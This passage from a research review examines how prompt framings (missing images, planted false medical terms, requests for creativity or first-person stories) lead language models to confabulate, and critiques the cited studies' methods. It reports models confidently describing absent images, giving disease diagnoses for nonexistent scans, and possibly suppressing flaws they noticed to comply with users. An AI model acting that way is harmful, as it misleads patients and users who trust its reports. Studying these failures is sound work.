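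They call the last of these a null-example prompt, but it isn't a null-shot cue in the sense used here, because it has the model list "relevant examples" of its own and doesn't mention a missing section. A model can follow this instruction without responding as if missing content were there.

They tested each copy once on competition maths (AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500), coding (HumanEval+) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). The baseline was the untrained model without any of the five prompts.

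| Opening prompt | Average before training | Average after training | Gain over the baseline of 40.62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 26.05% | 47.60% | +6.98 |
| Think | 39.31% | 46.99% | +6.37 |
| Code | 37.50% | 46.62% | +6.00 |
| Plan | 37.87% | 45.57% | +4.95 |
| Knowledge | 40.23% | 43.99% | +3.37 |

The examples prompt had the largest average gain, but its lead over the thinking prompt was tiny. The average weights all five tests equally, although AIME has 30 questions and MATH-500 has 500. Converting the scores back into questions gives 578 correct answers out of 975 for the examples prompt and 579 for the thinking prompt. With one training run and one test run for each, this is a tie. The abstract also reports that the examples prompt improved the most on AIME, but the thinking and planning prompts got the same score, 6 out of 30.

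The untrained model's low score with the examples prompt came almost entirely from HumanEval+, where it scored zero because it produced no code that the testing program could read. Its average on the other four tests was almost the same as without the prompt.

Training didn't make the model rely more on examples either. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, checked the replies to all the tests except HumanEval+ for illustrative examples. It found them in 77 replies from the untrained model with no added prompt, 159 from the untrained model with the examples prompt, and 57 after training with that prompt. In a sample reply about the number of divisors of 196, the trained model filled the space for examples with an ordinary step-by-step solution. Its replies were the shortest of the five on average, at 774 tokens compared with 1,039 for the thinking prompt. The researchers measured accuracy, length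 and styles of reasoning, but they didn't check whether any of the examples were invented or false.

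## References to missing images, files and facts

Questions about missing material test for confabulation more directly than accuracy scores, which can't show whether a model given a null-shot phrase made up any examples. If someone asks for the number on a licence plate but attaches no photograph, any plate number in the reply is made up.

### Questions about images that nobody attached

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tests what multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, do when the image is missing. The researchers assembled Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, with ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and handwriting. They sent the models the questions with no image and no further instructions.

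A mirage is a reply that describes an image that doesn't exist, without expressing uncertainty or treating the image as hypothetical. It differs from ordinary hallucination, such as an extra detail in a description of a real photograph, because the model invents the whole image and bases the rest of the conversation on it. In this report's terms, a mirage is a confabulation in response to a missing-input cue.

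GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants produced mirages more than 60% of the time, averaged over the categories. Newer versions of a model sometimes had higher average rates than older ones. The replies were specific, and different models often gave incompatible answers to the same question.

| Question | Replies |
|---|---|
| What tissue is on this slide? | Kidney (GPT-5); heart muscle (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
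| Which celestial object is in this image? | Saturn (GPT-4.1); Mars (Gemini 3 Pro); the Moon (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| What language is this newspaper in? | Spanish (Gemini 3 Pro); Chinese (Gemini 3 Pro with less reasoning) |

Gemini 3 Pro also reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that training on text alone gives a model substantial knowledge of the visual world. This may be why the invented slides and photographs are so plausible.

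The mirage rate only approximates the rate of invention. GPT-5 read every reply and flagged those that mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty, and the rest counted as mirages. The rate therefore leaves out hedged inventions, such as "this is probably a hawk", and may include vague replies that describe nothing. GPT-5 also judged its own replies, and the paper doesn't report checking GPT-5's judgements against those of human readers. With 200 questions, a rate of 60% for a single model has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The rates for single categories are much less precise, because each is based on ten questions.

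### Prompts that confirm the missing image

The questions themselves presuppose an image, so the 60% figure isn't the effect of a framing. Asadi and colleagues measured what framing adds by also running Phantom-0 with extra wording.

One addition described the model as a helpful vision-language assistant and instructed it to "base your statements on the visual evidence in the data". Evaluators commonly use such instructions to keep answers close to the image. Here it had the opposite effect, and most models answered confidently 90% to 100% of the time. The rate rose in all but one of the models with extended thinking. The cause is probably that the instruction implied there was visual evidence to use.

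The other addition was a line such as "Number of attachments: 1". Without it, the companies' chat applications pointed out missing images more often than the same companies' models did through an API, the interface that other programs use. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the applications have extra safeguards. With the line, the applications produced mirages at rates similar to the API's, and the API's rates rose sharply. A person who forgets to attach a photo doesn't usually write such a line, but software might add it when an upload has failed.

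Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached, when none was, and asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five image types: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

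Asadi and colleagues describe this as a bias towards disease. They may be right, but the test had no baseline to measure the bias against. People who ask for a diagnosis are more likely to be ill than people in general, and the prompt asked for one. Whatever the size of the bias, a patient whose photo failed to upload could receive a confident report of melanoma.

### Guessing without an image

A model can also invent an image and still choose the right answer, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did when it named the right footballer while quoting an example that didn't exist. Asadi and colleagues tested this by removing only the images from standard multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives accuracy without and with the images, calculated where necessary from the published counts.

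| Benchmark | Random guessing | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% → 61.5% | 44.9% → 63.5% | 32.1% → 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% → 65.5% | 49.2% → 65.9% | 37.9% → 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9% → 76.0% | 49.6% → 68.0% | 44.6% → 81.0% |

Every model did better than chance without the images. Asadi and colleagues report that, across four models and six benchmarks, models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. But they don't subtract the accuracy a model would get by guessing, which matters most on VQA-RAD, where the questions are yes-or-no. A model that scored 75% with the images could keep two-thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random.

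They also claim that accuracy without images was always higher than the gain from adding them. The counts in the table contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

The high scores without images probably come from clues in the questions and from patterns that models learned from public copies of the benchmarks. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. It beat the leading multimodal models on new questions from the same benchmark and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

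The most interesting comparison for framing is between two ways of asking GPT-5.1 a question with no image. In "mirage mode", the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing. In "guess mode", the prompt included a statement that the image had been removed and instructions to give a best guess and a reason. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, mirage mode did better in 23 subjects, guess mode in 5, and the two tied in 2. A split that uneven would be very unlikely if each subject were a coin flip.

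Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two ways of operating. They suggest that when it responds as if an image exists, it draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when it has been told to guess. This is possible, but the guess-mode prompt simultaneously disclosed that the image was missing, gave permission to guess and asked for a reason. A prompt that only disclosed the missing image would show how much of the drop comes from the disclosure alone. The comparison also covers only one model.

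Guess mode, which tells the model that there is no image and asks it to guess, may be the better prompt even though it lowers accuracy. In the published examples, the model answers from clues in the question and doesn't claim to see an image, so a reader can tell what the answer is based on. Asadi and colleagues compared only accuracy, so their results don't show how often the model still described an image after being told there wasn't one.

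### Objects missing from a real image

A user is at least as likely to send a real photograph and ask about something that isn't in it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six multimodal models on 654 requests that look reasonable but have a hidden flaw. In 142 of them, the flaw is an absent object. In one example, the photo shows a stove with no cookware, and the request is to describe the condition of the frying pan on the front-left burner.

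The other requests are ambiguous, rely on contradictory information in the image, or ask for something impossible. When a request referred to an absent object, a reply counted as correct if it said the object was missing or asked the user to supply or locate it. Another model, o1-mini, scored the replies.

Yan and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the object was present. The table covers only the absent objects.

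| Model | Pointed out the absence unprompted | Correct when asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 28.2% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.4% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.0% | 96.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 8.5% | 31.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 8.5% | 91.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 16.9% | 50.0% |

Not all of these failures involve invention. A model that explains how to pick up the pan without describing it has missed the problem, but it may not have added any false details to the user's.

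Yan and colleagues conclude that models often have the ability to notice the flaw but don't use it. This is convincing for o3, but the direct question is a poor test for some of the other models, because the right answer about an absent object was always "no". Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 96.5% of these questions right but only 3.3% of the questions about contradictions, where the right answer was always "yes". A model that answers "no" to nearly everything would get similar scores.

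Yan and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step, and scored the reasoning separately from the final answer. GPT-4o's reasoning identified the flaw in 40.9% of all requests, but its final answer did so in only 17.7%. They suggest that models suppress what they have noticed to comply with the user. For absent objects, however, the gap was only about 5 percentage points for GPT-4o, and there was none for o3. The larger gaps came mainly from the other kinds of flaw, so suppression explains little of why models describe absent objects.

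### Invented facts planted in text

A false detail in a written prompt works much like a missing image, because the request presupposes something that doesn't exist. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted fabricated details in clinical prompts for *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, says in its announcement *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that each fictional patient scenario contained one made-up term, such as a disease, symptom or test. The researchers counted how often the models accepted the false detail or elaborated on it.

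With default settings, the average rate across models was 66%, and GPT-4o's was 53%. Setting the temperature to zero did not significantly improve the results, as would be expected if elaborating on the fake term is usually the model's most likely response.

A single rate doesn't show how serious each of these inventions is. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave five models 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which name something that doesn't exist, so any substantive elaboration on those 45 is unsupported. They also sorted the errors by severity, because a clinician who trusts a made-up treatment protocol may harm a patient, while a made-up citation is more likely to waste time.

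Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation Using Agentic AI Natural Language-Based Frameworks*, tested whether revising a model's answers reduces hallucination. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 310 prompts about fictional places, people and phenomena, and GPT-4o then revised each answer twice. One prompt asks what the lost Library of Avencord looked like and what it gave to scholarship, and mentions a rumour that aliens left writings there.

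A further GPT-4o model rated each version on four measures, and Gosmar and Dahl combined them into one score:

score = (factual claims + appeals to evidence − fictional disclaimers − statements that the context is fictional) ÷ 12

A lower score is supposed to mean less hallucination. The average score fell from 0.001 to −0.131, and scores fell for 302 of the 310 prompts. But nearly all the change came from the two terms for labelling content as fiction, which rose by 0.75 and 0.83. Factual claims fell by only 0.015, and appeals to evidence rose by 0.020. Gosmar and Dahl acknowledge that the score measures how a reply presents its content, not whether the content is true. They have also withdrawn the first version's reported reductions of more than 800% and nearly 2,800%, which came from dividing by a starting score close to zero.

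Gosmar and Dahl also didn't start from a plain baseline. They told GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer even if this involved fiction and never to add a disclaimer, then told GPT-4o to add disclaimers. The study therefore mostly shows that the models followed opposite instructions.

Some of the disclaimers were themselves invented. The final reply about Avencord begins "Legend speaks of the grand Library of Avencord" and describes its towers and its scholars' discoveries, but there is no such legend. A reader would correctly doubt that the library existed, but might well believe that people tell stories about it. If the model had abstained, it would have said that the library appears to be made up.

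### Instructions meant to prevent invention

The simplest countermeasure is to tell the model to be careful. Yan and colleagues gave the models a cautious persona that put correctness above compliance and encouraged them to question the user's request. With this persona, the share of absent objects that the models pointed out rose from 28.2% to 50.7% for o3, from 44.4% to 54.2% for GPT-4o, and from 8.5% to 27.5% for InternVL2.5-8B. The other three models gained less than 4 percentage points, and even the best model still failed to point out the missing object in nearly half of the cases. The persona combined a role with explicit instructions, so the gains may have little to do with the role.

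Allowing or requiring the models to ask questions worked better. In one version, they could either answer or ask the user something first. In another, they had to begin with a question, which counted as correct if it showed awareness of the flaw. These results cover all four kinds of flaw, not just missing objects.

| Model | No added instruction | Question optional | Question required |
|---|---|---|---|
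| o3 | 31.5% | 32.8% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 58.2% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5% | 53.4% | 62.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 10.2% | 25.2% | 49.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.5% | 80.3% | 66.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 16.7% | 11.5% | 46.9% |

When questions were optional, o3 asked one only 14% of the time, so its score barely changed. Yan and colleagues report that every model benefited from the option to ask, but Phi-3.5-Vision got worse. The paper seems to have mistakenly compared Phi-3.5-Vision's new score with InternVL2.5-8B's original score.

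Requiring o3 and GPT-4o to ask a clarifying question clearly helped them identify the flaw. The test ended with the question, so it doesn't show whether they would then complete the task correctly. The requirement may also work partly as a hint, since telling a model to ask for clarification implies that something is unclear.

Omar and colleagues added a one-line caution to prompts containing planted medical details, saying that the information might be inaccurate. The average error rate fell by a third, from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's fell by more than half, from 53% to 23%. One of the senior researchers told Mount Sinai that the caution cut errors "nearly in half", which overstates the average reduction.

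The same group tested GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's automated summary of that study, gives GPT-5's rate as 65% without mitigation and 7.67% with it. These figures need checking against the study. If they are right, GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o by default, but a caution lowered its rate much more than GPT-4o's.

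The benefits of these instructions are easier to establish than their drawbacks. Every request Yan and colleagues used had a flaw, and every scenario in the test of planted details contained a fake term, so neither test could show how often a cautious model would deny that a visible frying pan was there or refuse to discuss a real but rare disease.

If 5 of every 100 requests mention something that isn't there, a model that must always ask a question first would also interrupt the 95 sound requests. That could be acceptable before a robot moves something heavy, but it would be tiresome in a chatbot that captions holiday photos. An optional question or a one-line caution should be less disruptive, but measuring the difference would require a mixture of sound and flawed requests. For each instruction, researchers would then report the share of flawed requests for which the model still invented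 something and the share of sound requests that led to a needless question or refusal.

Some checks don't depend on wording. *Mirage* describes a companion study, by several of the same researchers, of a system for reading heart images. Software compared the models' answers with the ones they gave when the question was rephrased and when the image was removed. If removing the image hardly changes an answer, the model probably isn't using it. The researchers report that this check reduced the system's mirage rate to zero without lowering its diagnostic accuracy, but it required running each question several times.

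A missing attachment should be even easier to catch, because the software that sends the prompt can check whether a file is attached. If the file is missing, the software could ask the user to upload the image again before the model responds, without affecting requests whose images arrived intact. Alternatively, it could tell the model how many files are attached. Asadi and colleagues showed how much harm it can do to tell a model that one file is attached when there are none, but they didn't test whether correctly reporting zero files would prevent mirages.

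## Instructions to be creative or think divergently

A request for creativity changes what kind of answer the model should give. Unlike a question about a missing photograph, it doesn't presuppose anything false. Researchers use "creative" for at least four different changes, the last of which isn't a framing because it leaves the prompt's wording unchanged.

| Change | Example | How it could add false claims |
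|---|---|---|
| Asking for originality | "Give an answer few people would think of." | The usual answer to a factual question is often the true one, so avoiding it can mean avoiding the truth. |
| Asking for many answers | "Give ten reasons." | The model may run out of true answers and fill the remaining places. |
| Asking for a story | "Describe it as a scene." | A scene needs details such as weather and dialogue, which the record may not supply. |
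| Raising the temperature | 1.0 instead of 0.6 | Less likely tokens, including wrong names and dates, come up more often. |

Instructions to be creative or think divergently don't have to cause confabulation. A model can list ten jobs Shakespeare might have had in 1587 without claiming he held any of them. But if the prompt asks for ten jobs he did have, the model can't comply without inventing some.

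The first two changes are instructions to think divergently. Experiments often combine them with other techniques, such as the assigned roles and group conversation that *LLM Discussion* used.

### A survey without an experiment

*A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) is one source for the idea that creative prompts encourage hallucination. The survey reports no experiment of its own. It describes a divergent phase, in which training, prompts and conversation stimulate hallucinations, and a convergent phase, in which people or models pick out the useful ones.

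Much of the survey's argument is by analogy. The survey compares factual hallucinations to Copernicus's theory that the Earth orbits the Sun, which others first dismissed as an error, and unfaithful outputs to Fleming's accidental discovery of penicillin. These comparisons are poor because Copernicus backed his theory with astronomical calculations and Fleming noticed something that had really happened in a dish, while a made-up citation has no such support.

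The survey also recommends asking for "something clever, humorous, original, compelling, or interesting". It says a human study validated this wording as effective for "human hallucination", but the study it cites is about jazz improvisation. It adds that this strategy is the most widely adopted in research on divergent thinking in language models, but popularity wouldn't show that the wording makes a model produce more false claims. In *Critical Confabulation*, the prompt with these words hardly changed the average score, and that score didn't measure invention.

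Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that research on the link between creativity and hallucination is limited and that the field lacks suitable datasets. He, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Shakespearean Sparks*, still cite the survey for the statement that greater creativity "usually comes with" more hallucination. Their own temperature experiment is better evidence.

### Fusing chemistry with tarot

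In *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs*, Sato (2025) compared two prompts about the periodic table and tarot cards, 30 and 29 tokens long. In the fused prompt, the user wants to combine the two into "a scientific prediction method" and asks where to start. In the separate prompt, the user asks for an analysis of their similarities and differences. A third prompt combines aperiodic tilings (patterns that never repeat) with traditional crafts, a more natural pairing.

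Sato collected three replies per model to the fused prompt and two to each of the other prompts. OpenAI's o3 scored every reply five times, on a scale from 0 (entirely factual) to 10 ("pure hallucination or speculation").

| Model | Fused | Separate | Tilings and crafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.53 | 3.40 | 2.20 |
| o3 | 4.67 | 2.60 | 2.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.87 | not tested | not tested |
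| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.07 | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| DeepSeek | 7.73 | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.20 | 3.00 | 2.30 |

All five models given both the fused and the separate prompt scored higher with the fused one. Sato concludes that forcing incompatible ideas together promotes hallucination, while a sensible combination doesn't.

Scores varied widely between replies to the same prompt, which the overall averages don't show. GPT-4o's three replies to the fused prompt averaged 7.0, 6.6 and 3.0, and one of its replies to the separate prompt scored 4.0, higher than the lowest of these. Sato's significance tests treat all 15 scores as separate observations, but the five scores for each reply mostly measure how consistent o3 is. The gaps of about 5 points for the two DeepSeek models are harder to attribute to chance.

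A bigger problem is that the scale doesn't separate speculation from falsehood. o3 gave one of GPT-4o's replies a 7 despite finding no misstated concrete chemical facts in it. Sato also describes the replies as mostly speculative or metaphorical, unlike hallucinations that get a fact wrong. DeepSeek did make a checkable claim, that the Star tarot card has an alchemical tie to aqua regia, a mixture of acids. o3 flagged this claim on the mistaken grounds that aqua regia was discovered long after the tarot's imagery was fixed, when in fact medieval alchemists already knew the acid.

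The two main prompts also set different tasks, and neither includes an instruction to be creative. The fused prompt presupposes that tarot can contribute to a scientific method, so it resembles a missing-input cue more than a creative instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro questioned that premise, and all its scores were between 2 and 4. A closer comparison would keep the request to develop a prediction method and replace tarot with a field such as crystallography.

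These results come from a single-author study of one incompatible pair of subjects. Sato discloses having designed the experiment in a dialogue with a language model, takes responsibility for the design, and says the scores still need validating against human judgements. The results are a reason to test more pairs, but they don't show how much asking a model to be creative increases invention.

### Asking for original connections

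Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction to be creative. Their benchmark, CREATE, has 931 questions that ask for different ways to connect two things, such as the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and any member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Each answer is a path of links. In one, Abdul-Jabbar studied at the University of California, Los Angeles, which employs Jared Diamond, a member of the Academy.

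The main score, called creative utility, adds up the value of the paths:

utility = *q*₁ + *γq*₂*d*₂ + *γ*²*q*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *q* is a path's quality, from 1 to 5, which depends on how specific its weakest link is. For example, sharing a stepfather is more specific than sharing a nationality. Any false link reduces a path's quality to zero. The distance *d*, from 0 to 1, measures how much a path differs from those already counted, and *γ* gives later paths less weight.

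If *γ* is 0.9, a first path of quality 4 contributes 4 points, and a second of quality 3 with a distance of 0.5 contributes 0.9 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.35. A third path with an invented link contributes 0, so a model that lists five true paths and fifty false ones scores the same as one that lists only the five true paths.

The baseline prompt already asked for multiple, diverse connections. The creative version added, "Be creative in the type of relationships explored and generated." Across models, the two prompts produced similar utility and similar numbers of factual paths.

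This is some evidence that adding a request for originality does little harm, but it doesn't establish the effect on the invention rate, because ten factual paths could come with two false ones or with twenty. The baseline also asked for many different answers, so the comparison can't show whether asking for them adds false claims.

The printed examples suggest that asking for more connections might lead models to pad their answers. With the creative prompt, GPT-5-mini connected Abdul-Jabbar to Spike Lee through an unnamed "documentary film" and to Quincy Jones through "A non-profit organization". These look like padding. But Claude Haiku 4.5 did much the same with the baseline prompt, linking him to "Books on history and culture" that "Academic scholars" had reviewed. The summary of its reasoning includes doubts about whether various people belonged to the Academy, yet the model gave six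 paths without a caveat. A direct test would compare the share of false paths when a prompt asks for one, five or twenty connections.

The scoring may also understate how well the creative prompt worked. Another model judged whether each link was true, and one of the researchers checked 346 links with web searches. The judge accepted 77% of the links that the researcher found to be correct. If its errors were independent, it would accept only 46% of paths with three true links (0.77³). It had particular trouble with little-known people and things, which a search for unusual connections would turn up. If the creative prompt led to more true but obscure paths, the judge could have rejected many of them.

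Caution, however, lowers the creative utility score. Wadhwa and colleagues partly attribute Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor result to its tendency to avoid answers that might not be factual. It averaged 4.6 factual paths per question, compared with 22.6 for GPT-5.5. Stopping when well-supported connections run out is sensible, but it doesn't raise a model's score.

They also tried verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers with a probability for each, so that it doesn't always return the most typical one. This produced very few valid or factual paths. A path is valid only if each link starts where the last one ended, so some of the failures may be badly formed answers, and the result doesn't show that verbalized sampling makes models invent more. In ordinary use, the probabilities might even help a reader tell a guess from a well-supported answer, if they were reasonably accurate.

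Asking the model repeatedly produced the largest gains. In one version, the model saw its previous answers and had to give a different one. In the other, it answered the baseline prompt several times independently. Both produced more useful connections but took much more computation. For someone who wants varied ideas and has time to check them, repeated requests are likely to work better than adding "be creative".

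### Associative steps in reasoning

A model can also stray from its evidence without being asked to be creative. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning about an image before they answer. They divided the reasoning, mainly from R1-Onevision-7B, into segments. GPT-5 proposed a label of normal or divergent for each segment, and three annotators checked the labels. In divergent segments, the model made associations instead of relying on what the image showed. The hallucination rate in these segments was about five times that in normal ones.

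This correlation within the reasoning can't show what a creative instruction would do, because no prompt asked the model to be imaginative. One asked for a detailed description of the image and another for a one-word answer. The labels may also be partly circular, since a false claim could itself lead to a step being labeled associative. If a model's reasoning mentions a dog that isn't in the picture, for example, that is a good reason to give the step that label.

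Even if associative steps do cause hallucinations, the effect of an instruction would depend on how many such steps it added. Suppose that 10% of steps are associative, and that 25% of these contain hallucinations, compared with 5% of other steps. The overall rate is then 7%. An instruction that doubled the share of associative steps would raise the overall rate only to 9%, even though hallucinations are five times as common in associative steps as in others.

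Ma and colleagues also tested for a causal link by intervening as the model wrote. They made words less likely when the model's uncertainty about their connection to the image was high. Doing this only in divergent steps reduced the sentence-level hallucination score of another model, PixelReasoner-7B, from 22.0 to 15.4, compared with 21.8 when they did it only in normal steps. This suggests that most of the preventable hallucinations occur in divergent steps. But the program identified those steps by the same kind of uncertainty that it then reduced, so the normal steps had little to reduce.

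In a direct test, researchers could ask a model to describe each image in detail, with and without the word "imaginative" in the prompt. They could then count the objects in each description that are not in the image, and check whether adding the word had also increased the number of associative steps.

### Temperature and variety

Raising the temperature can add both variety and errors, even if the prompt stays the same. But if the model's most likely answer is wrong, a higher temperature can make the right one come up more often.

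He et al. tested four open Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on trivia and search questions that each had at least three acceptable answers. They collected 50 replies per question from the same prompt and calculated two scores.

- Hallucination was the share of replies that didn't contain a correct answer.
- Creativity was the number of groups of correct replies with different meanings, as sorted by an embedding model.

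When they raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, both scores went up. They illustrate this with Llama 3 8B on trivia questions.

Both definitions are narrow. "I don't know" counts as a hallucination because it contains no correct answer. The creativity score sensibly excludes false answers, but it measures variety, and many of the alternative answers in the trivia set are different names for the same thing. A model can therefore score higher by switching between "Holland" and "the Netherlands", which takes little creativity.

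The definitions also mean that the two scores can't keep rising together as they do between temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0. If every reply is wrong, the hallucination score is 100% and creativity is zero, so at some temperature, further randomness must reduce creativity as the correct answers disappear.

The same study also took answers from the models' intermediate layers, the stages of computation before the final output. Some of these layers balanced variety and accuracy better than the last one, so the trade-off between the two varies by layer. He and colleagues also report that larger models were both more creative and more prone to hallucination. But the study covered only four models from three Llama generations, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from differences in training.

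None of this measures the effect of the words "be creative". Lowering the temperature also isn't a general cure for confabulation, as Omar and colleagues found with planted medical details.

### Can a model become more creative without hallucinating more?

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025), three methods for reducing hallucination had different effects on creativity. The researchers had expected the methods to make models less creative, as they should if more creativity always meant less accuracy. They tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on programming problems and stories, both with growing lists of constraints, and compared the results with those of the same model without the method.

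| Method | How it works | Change in divergent creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | The model drafts an answer, asks itself checking questions and revises the draft. | Mostly up, by as much as 12.5% on programming and about 2% to 8% on stories |
| DoLa | The software compares predictions from a late layer and an early one, and favours tokens that gained support in between. | Mostly down, by up to 2.5% on programming and about 2% to 8% on stories |
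| Retrieval | The software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. | Between about −5% and +3%, on programming only |

The changes in the last column are relative to the baseline score. Convergent creativity, which requires a correct program or a coherent story that meets the constraints, hardly changed with any method.

For programs, divergent creativity was the share of techniques that didn't appear in a set of about 30 human solutions. The formula doesn't require the program to work, so a failed program with an unusual technique still counts as creative. For stories, the score measured how rarely short word sequences recurred. A change in length could change that score even if the ideas stayed the same.

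Banerjee and colleagues measured creativity before and after applying each method, but not how many false claims the method removed from these tasks. Their finding is evidence against a fixed trade-off only if Chain of Verification also reduced hallucination here. The method was developed to reduce hallucination, but it is not obvious what would count as a false claim in a made-up story, and a fault in a program is a different kind of error.

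Another possible explanation is that the checking questions gave the model a second attempt. That would fit the results from CREATE, where asking again worked better than asking for creativity. Either way, asking a model to check and revise its work needn't make the output more conventional, though the small losses with DoLa show that some methods may still do so.

### Invented scenes in a memoir

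Asking for a story more obviously calls for invented detail, though Sui and colleagues didn't test the effect of such a request when they compared hallucinated and true text. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) examined the results of asking for stories about a real life, using a book of 366 daily entries about her own. Each entry tells one remembered scene in the first person and draws a lesson from it.

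GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini-high wrote the entries in 2025. According to the surviving records, they received a template, two sample entries with some personal facts, and a quotation for each day. They didn't receive her memoirs or other records. In 2026, another model compared every scene with those sources.

| Result of the check | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The record supports the scene | 12 | 3.3% |
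| The setting or person is real, but the scene is invented | 227 | 62.0% |
| Nothing in the record supports the scene | 108 | 29.5% |
| The record contradicts the scene | 19 | 5.2% |

Some invented details recurred, including children that Renze doesn't have and voyages across the open ocean. According to the record, she was in a serious car accident as a teenager, but several entries refer to one in adulthood. Readers would easily believe this because it is so close to a real event.

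Overall, 354 entries, or 96.7%, failed the check. Renze calls this a verification failure rather than a rate of fabrication, because an event can happen without leaving a record. Most of the unsupported scenes are probably inventions, since the models had no access to her unrecorded private life and could have described a real event from it only by luck. The supported scenes were mostly public facts about her career, such as joining the software company Evernote as its eighth employee.

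Models assigned the labels, but the main result held when two other models each rechecked a sample of 60 entries. They agreed with the first check 95% and 98% of the time on whether a scene had support. They agreed much less often on the four categories (63% and 82%), mainly because the rules didn't clearly define what counted as a real setting.

Renze suggests that first-person narrative encourages invention, but the study has no baseline in which the same models gave facts about her life without the story form. The task also required a personal scene every day from models that had very little information about her. This requirement probably explains most of the 96.7%. In *Critical Confabulation*, requiring an event likewise forced models to invent one.

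Renze repeated the task for 60 of the days with newer models. Neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Sonnet 5 produced any supported scenes from the original inputs. When GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from her records, only 10 of its 60 scenes were supported. That version also included an instruction to use only corroborated material and to say when it didn't know, so the improvement can't be attributed to the excerpts alone.

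Researchers could isolate the effect of the story form by giving a model the same records with two different prompts. One would ask for events relevant to the day's quotation, and the other would ask for a first-person scene about such events. Both would allow the model to reply that the records contained nothing suitable.

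## What changes inside the model

Comparing replies can show that a framing makes a model invent more, but it rarely shows why, because different causes can produce the same false sentence. At least four explanations are plausible.

| Explanation | How the framing would work | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The model continues a kind of text in which invention is normal, such as a historical novel. | Invented details appear even in answers that the model gets right when asked plainly. |
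| Permission | The model obeys wording that allows guessing. | The extra inventions disappear when someone deletes the permission and keeps the rest of the prompt. |
| Presupposition | The model accepts that the image, examples or event exist. | The extra inventions concern only the missing thing, and they disappear when the prompt says it may not exist. |
| Weaker abstention | "I don't know" becomes a less likely reply. | The extra inventions come almost entirely from questions that the model declined when asked plainly, even without permission or a false premise. |

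These explanations can overlap. Permission to invent probably works partly by making abstention less likely, for example.

Researchers can also look inside a model. If they only measure its internal states, they learn which ones accompany invention. If they change a state and the replies change too, they have causal evidence. Weaker abstention has the best evidence of this kind, because changing whether a name registers as familiar can switch refusals on and off. There is some causal evidence for permission, from models that researchers openly told to hallucinate. For imitation and presupposition, the internal evidence is only correlational or indirect. None of the interventions described here started from a historian persona or a null-shot cue, so even the causal evidence doesn't show how those framings work. (The layer comparison by He and colleagues also looked inside models, but it kept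 the prompt the same.)

### How persona vectors work

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to those numbers. A persona vector is the average difference in these numbers, or activations, between replies that show a trait and replies that don't. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps.

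1. From a short description of the trait, a language model writes five pairs of opposed system prompts, one to elicit the trait and one to suppress it. It also writes 40 questions and a scoring guide.
2. The model under study answers half of the questions with both kinds of prompt. The other half are for testing.
3. The researchers average the activations over each set of replies.
4. They subtract one average from the other.

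In the notation of *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), the vector at layer *l* is

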